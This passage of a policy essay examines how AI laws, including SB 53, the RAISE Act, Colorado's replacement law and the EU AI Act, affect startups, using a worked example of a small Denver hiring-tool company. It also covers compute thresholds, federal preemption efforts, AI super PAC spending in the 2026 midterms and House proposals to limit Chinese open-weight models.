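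Later research found modest average costs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites studies in which technology companies' profits fell by 2.1 percent, and in which firms stored 26 percent less data but their production costs rose by only 0.1 to 0.6 percent. According to the paper, the finding that small firms bore most of the cost is more reliable than any one estimate of its size.

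These results are most relevant to AI laws that cover companies of every size, such as rules on how employers or landlords use AI. A startup would have to comply with such laws from its first customer, as it does with the privacy law. The results are much less relevant to laws that cover only a few frontier developers.

### A French rule for firms with 50 employees

Lawmakers can reduce the burden on startups by exempting companies below a certain size, but a company just below the threshold then has a reason not to grow. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, studies this in France, where a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council, form a health and safety committee and take on other duties.

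Aghion and colleagues found unusually many firms just below 50 employees, and a smaller share of those firms innovated. To check that the rule was responsible, they looked at how firms responded when demand rose in their export markets. Most firms innovated more, but those just under the threshold responded much less. They estimate that the rule acts like a 2.6 percent tax on profits and reduces innovation in the whole economy by 5.7 percent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 percent. That is a large cost, since Clancy valued a tenth of a point of American growth for a single year at about $1.2 trillion.

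The rule discouraged small improvements but not radical innovation, because a firm that expects to grow far beyond 50 employees has little reason to stop at 49. A startup that hopes to build a frontier model is much more like that firm than like one that expects to stay near 50 employees.

Where lawmakers set the threshold also matters. If a rule that costs $300,000 to follow applies from $2 million in revenue, a company that reaches that level loses 15 percent of its revenue and may well decide to stay small. At a threshold of $500 million, the same cost is 0.06 percent of revenue, too little to give a company reason to limit its growth. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends this approach for India, whose privacy law lets the government reserve the heaviest duties for the largest data processors.

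Perault isn't reassured when told that a rule covers only three or five companies. He says his firm wants many companies at the frontier, including ones that are startups now. That is a good reason to oppose licenses, which a government can refuse, but a weak reason to oppose reports or tests that cost a tiny share of a frontier company's budget.

### What studies of AI rules have found

There is much less research on AI laws than on privacy law. The appliedAI Institute for Europe examined 628 German AI startups, using a language model to classify their products under the AI Act and lawyers to review the results. Of the 559 startups it could classify, 25.4 percent had at least one product in the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties. The European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk.

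The institute presents this as evidence that the Commission underestimated the burden. But the Commission counted applications, while the institute counted startups, which had about four applications each. If high-risk applications were spread among startups at random, a quarter of startups would have at least one even if only about 7 percent of applications were high-risk. A startup's applications usually resemble one another, so the true rate is probably higher and could still exceed the Commission's range.

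The institute also found that high-risk startups had raised money much as other startups had. Investors may not mind the law, or they may not have thought about it yet. European lawmakers provisionally agreed in May 2026 to postpone the high-risk duties until at least December 2027, so the startups haven't had to pay most of the cost. Small companies will also get simpler paperwork and lower fees, though nobody knows how much they will save.

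In a survey reported in Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of developers at small European technology companies said they had removed or weakened features to comply with regulation, while 60 percent said they had not. The survey does not distinguish useful features from dangerous ones, so some of the losses may have been what regulators intended.

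### Customers, compute and capital

Regulation can also help a startup sell its products. A hospital may trust Microsoft because it knows the name, but it doesn't have that reason to trust a company founded last year. If both have to pass the same test, the startup can show that its product is safe. One adviser quoted in TechRound's *Experts Comment* says that large customers already demand AI Act documents before signing contracts, and that startups that prepare them early have an advantage. Andreessen Horowitz's roadmap also says that developers benefit from clear and predictable rules.

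Compute is a much bigger obstacle than compliance for anyone who wants to build a frontier model. By the earlier estimate, a training run of 10^26 operations costs roughly $130 million, and $300,000 in compliance costs is about 0.2 percent of that. Even without regulation, five people in a garage couldn't pay for the chips. Compliance matters more to startups that build applications, because they can begin with very little money.

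Europe's startups also had less capital long before the AI Act. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* reports that annual venture investment over the past decade averaged 0.2 percent of GDP in the EU and 0.7 percent in the United States, so Europe would have needed to raise three and a half times as much to match the American share. A 26 percent drop in deals is serious, but it can explain only a small part of that gap. Accelerationists who blame regulation for Europe's lack of large AI companies therefore leave out most of the problem.

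In the United States, AI seems to be helping new companies. *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship* (Gupta, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that after ChatGPT came out, startups whose work AI could do became more productive and raised new rounds of funding faster. It also found that venture investors made smaller, more frequent investments and that more companies started up. A small team using AI may also spend less on writing compliance documents, although it would still need someone to take responsibility for them.

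Total AI funding is high, but most of it doesn't go to small startups. The European Commission's *Funding the AI Economy* (2025) says that AI accounts for nearly half of the world's venture capital. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), very large deals made up about 73 percent of global AI investment. If the same proportion holds for venture capital, AI startups outside those deals would share about 13 percent of the world's venture funding. A few very large deals could therefore push the total to a record even while small companies struggled.

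Booming investment makes it hard to argue that regulation is now the greatest threat to AI startups, as Andreessen and Horowitz claimed in 2024. Regulation could still harm startups later, since many of the rules they fear have not yet taken effect. The number of first investments in young companies would be a better measure of this harm than total funding, especially in places where a broad AI law has just come into force.

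## What recent AI laws and bills ask of startups

Startup investors fought hardest against frontier-model laws, which exempt nearly every startup. Laws on how businesses use AI are much more likely to apply to a startup, especially one that sells software for hiring, lending or housing.

### The main laws

The fight over laws on frontier AI models began with California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024 and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a month later. It would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of such a model would have had to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor every year, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to keep it from causing mass deaths or $500 million in damage.

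Training a model would have brought a company under the bill only if the training cost at least $100 million. A company that adapted someone else's model would have been responsible for the result only if it spent more than $10 million on the adaptation. Opponents still described the bill as a threat to startups. The better objection was that the duty of care might have led companies such as Meta to stop publishing the weights that startups build on. Newsom, by contrast, wrote that the bill ignored smaller models that might turn out to be just as dangerous.

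Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, in September 2025. It has no audit or shutdown requirements and no duty of reasonable care, and most of its duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers of frontier models must still publish basic reports and tell the state about serious incidents. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after insisting on amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

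Colorado's AI Act of 2024 never took effect. The state repealed and replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, drops the yearly assessments that Andreessen Horowitz disliked. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the law as shifting its focus from the technology to its effects on people.

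| Law | Who it covers | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Safety plan, yearly audit, shutdown ability, reasonable care | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Died by veto in 2024 |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
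| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Much like SB 53, but with incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Colorado AI Act | Makers and users of AI for important decisions about people | Yearly assessments, notices, appeals | $20,000 per violation | Repealed before it took effect |
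| Colorado SB 26-189 | Makers and users of AI that materially influences such decisions | Documentation, notices, human review | $20,000 per violation | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All developers of such models, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Documentation and, for the largest models, risk tests and incident reports | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
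| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Makers and users of AI for hiring, credit, education and similar purposes | Risk management, data checks, logs, human oversight, registration | As above, but whichever is lower for small companies | Duties start in December 2027 at the earliest |

The fines under the frontier laws are small for the companies that might have to pay them. For example, the largest fine for one violation of SB 53 is at most 0.2 percent of a covered company's annual revenue.

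### A 15-person company that screens job applicants

Suppose a 15-person company in Denver downloads an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters. It trains the model further on 250,000 old job applications, then sells it to American and European employers as a tool for ranking applicants.

By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. If each application has 2,000 tokens, the company trains on 500 million tokens, which takes 6 × 30 billion × 500 million operations, or 9 × 10^19. One H100 chip could do this in under three days, for about $125 at $2 an hour.

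The thresholds in SB 53 and the RAISE Act are 10^26 operations, about a million times as many as the company used. Building on a very large model doesn't make the company a frontier developer under SB 53, which counts the compute a developer has used itself. SB 1047 wouldn't have covered the company either, because the company spent $125 adapting the model and the bill's threshold was $10 million.

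Europe's rules for general-purpose models also don't apply to the company, because it modifies its model using well under a thousandth of the compute that went into the original. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies a model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original compute.

Under Europe's rules on how AI is used, a tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk regardless of how much compute went into it or how small its maker is. Researchers estimated that complying would cost a 50-person company €216,000 to €319,000. The same amount would be 14 to 27 percent of a 15-person company's annual payroll, though simpler paperwork for small companies should reduce the cost.

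Colorado's new law probably applies too, because a ranking can materially influence who gets a job. The company must give employers documentation about its tool, and the employers must tell applicants about it and offer meaningful human review. The law is part of the state's Consumer Protection Act, which allows a fine of up to $20,000 per violation and counts each affected person as a separate violation. Mishandling 50 applicants could therefore lead to $1 million in fines, as much as the largest fine for one violation of SB 53, a fine that only companies with over $500 million in revenue can face.

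A fine that size is unlikely in practice. Colorado's attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise isn't binding and that the final rules will appear only shortly before they take effect. He asked for at least 12 months to comply. He pointed out that the state had published no estimate of compliance costs, which makes it hard to judge whether the rules are worth it.

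California has its own rules on automated decisions, which start on the same day as Colorado's. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that the rules apply only to businesses covered by the state's privacy law. That law mostly covers companies with revenue above about $26 million or data on at least 100,000 people, so the Denver company may not be covered. It will probably still have to give its larger customers, which are covered, the information they need to comply.

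Other laws also affect the company mainly through its customers. Since 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of tools like this one. Illinois has had a law on AI in employment since January 2026, according to the compliance site AI Law Tracker. A 15-person company with customers across the country might have to track rules in five places, and none of those rules regulates frontier models.

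This complicates the case for helping startups by regulating AI's use instead of its development. The laws that apply to the startup all regulate use, and none of the laws on development apply to it. Andreessen Horowitz can reply that it only wants to punish discrimination after it happens, which would save the startup money at first.

Existing discrimination law can be expensive too. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a rejected applicant, Derek Mobley, sue the software company Workday under that law, without relying on any AI law, on the theory that Workday acted as an agent of the employers who used its screening tools. A startup in the same position could spend far more on lawyers than on documentation, and it would have no official standard for how much testing was enough. Still, a founder with a year's worth of money might reasonably prefer the risk of a lawsuit to the certainty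 of paperwork.

### Compute thresholds

Lawmakers like compute thresholds because a developer can calculate how many operations a training run will take before starting it, while nobody can predict a model's abilities as precisely. A threshold also exempts small companies without making them apply. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using thresholds as a first filter to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

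The same paper advises regulators to update the thresholds and to combine them with other measures.

A fixed threshold goes out of date because it covers more models as companies spend more on compute. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

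Better training methods let developers build very capable models with fewer than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, Anthropic did so with most of the 2026 Claude models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act therefore don't count some of the world's most capable models as frontier models. Anthropic remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duty to report on each new frontier model wouldn't apply to models below it. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which he signed in its place.

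Lowering the threshold to 10^25 operations would probably include those models again, but it could also include startups. If 10^26 operations cost about $130 million, 10^25 cost about $13 million, which a well-funded startup can afford. Such a startup would have to rely on the $500 million revenue test to avoid the heaviest duties.

The revenue test also has a gap, because a company that earns nothing could still build an extremely dangerous model. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in 2025, when it had no product to sell. That year, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers by their total spending on AI research. This seems better than either test, because it would cover a rich laboratory that trains efficiently or has no sales, and would still exempt the Denver company.

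Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far. If it covered every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in that run, it would capture about 14 to 16 new models a year, which is a manageable number. It could still miss a model that reached the frontier with unusually little compute.

### The fight over state laws

Accelerationists mainly want to solve the problem of conflicting state laws by having federal law override them. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the moratorium on July 1 by a vote of 99 to 1. Many Republicans disliked the moratorium too, partly because it threatened state laws protecting children and musicians.

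That moratorium would have helped the Denver company a lot, because it covered laws on automated decisions as well as frontier models. But it would not have replaced those laws with federal rules.

After supporters failed to attach a similar measure to the annual defense bill, Trump signed an executive order on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and he told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order singled out Colorado's AI Act.

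An executive order can't repeal a state law, which only Congress or the courts can override. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, which defends state AI laws, has made this argument against every federal attempt at preemption since Trump's order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order may still have pressured states. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's AI Act in April 2026, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended as a result. Colorado replaced the act a month after the lawsuit, but its governor and businesses had wanted changes since 2024, so the order and the lawsuit were not the only causes.

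Congress tried again in June, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Labor unions and consumer groups opposed it, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

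On July 23 Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its cosponsors. The bill would set national standards for transparency, outside audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

Neither proposal would help the Denver company much. A freeze on laws about AI development would suspend SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which don't apply to the company, and would probably leave the laws on hiring tools in place. Large developers would benefit most, because they would have one set of frontier rules to follow instead of several. To help startups that build applications, Congress would have to override state laws on discrimination and consumer protection, the kind of preemption that Democrats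 and many state officials resist most.

### What the industry's election money achieved

The AI industry spent heavily on both sides of the November 2026 midterm elections, mostly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

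Leading the Future, a fund that Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz backed from the start, wants a national law that overrides state ones. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has substantial backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on the condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections, and that Dario Amodei personally gave the super PAC network $1 million.

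More than a quarter of the $79 million went to one Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety, so the spending led to little change in policy.

The networks then became more cautious. In late October, Sledge found that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the race.

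Spending on safe seats makes a super PAC's record look better than it is. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that was a model for the AI groups. Its candidates won all 74 races where they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White found that the AI groups' candidates also did well in safe races and mostly lost the rest.

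The election results are weaker evidence of voters' views on AI regulation than either side would like. Most of the Republicans whom the AI groups backed lost, including those who had support from Public First, but Republicans did badly that year anyway. Voters also rejected data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, but people can oppose a data center without supporting SB 53. The elections do show that spending $79 million didn't make light regulation popular. Sam Altman had conceded in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

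### Prospects in the new Congress

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. They will take over in January 2027, but Trump can still veto their bills, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that the threat of a veto should push members who want strict AI rules toward lighter ones that Trump could sign.

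A compromise would probably resemble the FRONTIER Act, with federal rules for the largest developers in return for overriding state laws on the same subject. Its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass by January 3. Amodei's proposed law to pace frontier AI development would go much further, and Trump seems less likely to accept it. A broad moratorium on state AI laws, like the one proposed in 2025, is also unlikely, since the Republican-controlled Senate rejected that one 99 to 1.

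Congress will most likely pass nothing soon. State laws would then stay in force, and the Colorado, California and New York rules would all start on January 1. That would be manageable for large developers, because SB 53 and the RAISE Act are so similar. Startups that sell hiring or lending software would be worse off, because the laws that apply to them differ much more from state to state.

### Limits on Chinese open-weight models

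Startups may also face limits on which models they can build on. On November 20, 2026, two House committees published an investigation of Chinese open-weight models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) presents the models as an attempt to get American companies addicted to them. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American alternatives.

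IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company has paid a Chinese developer anything, so most of this use would not show up in spending figures.

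Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, estimated in 2025 that 20 to 30 percent of startups used open models and that about 80 percent of those used Chinese ones. This rough estimate by one investor implies that 16 to 24 percent of all startups used Chinese open models.

The committees compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to spend about $5 billion to help remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee also warns that Chinese models may behave differently from American ones in ways that ordinary tests don't detect. This is a real concern because nobody can inspect billions of parameters for a hidden flaw the way an engineer can read a program.

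The comparison is weaker on data and on the difficulty of removal. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers doesn't have to send anything to China, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk to users' data. Models can also be replaced without sending workers up towers. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model built into a larger system could take six months, but most of its models would be easier to swap.

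For the Denver company, six months would still be a serious setback. Training a replacement would cost another $125 or so, but the company would also have to check that the new model ranked applicants as accurately and fairly as the old one. If two engineers who cost $200,000 a year each spent six months on this, the company would pay $200,000, which is close to the estimated cost of complying with Europe's high-risk rules.

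The committees' proposal is narrower than a ban, so a startup that never sells to the government or its contractors could keep using Qwen. But large customers often apply the strictest rule to all their suppliers, so a startup might have to switch models to keep those customers.

Two accelerationist arguments conflict here. Wanting the world to run on American technology is a reason to keep Chinese models out of American companies, but those models give startups cheap tools. Funding good American open-weight models, as the committees also recommend, would serve both aims. If restrictions come before the American models are available, startups will pay more for their tools in the meantime.
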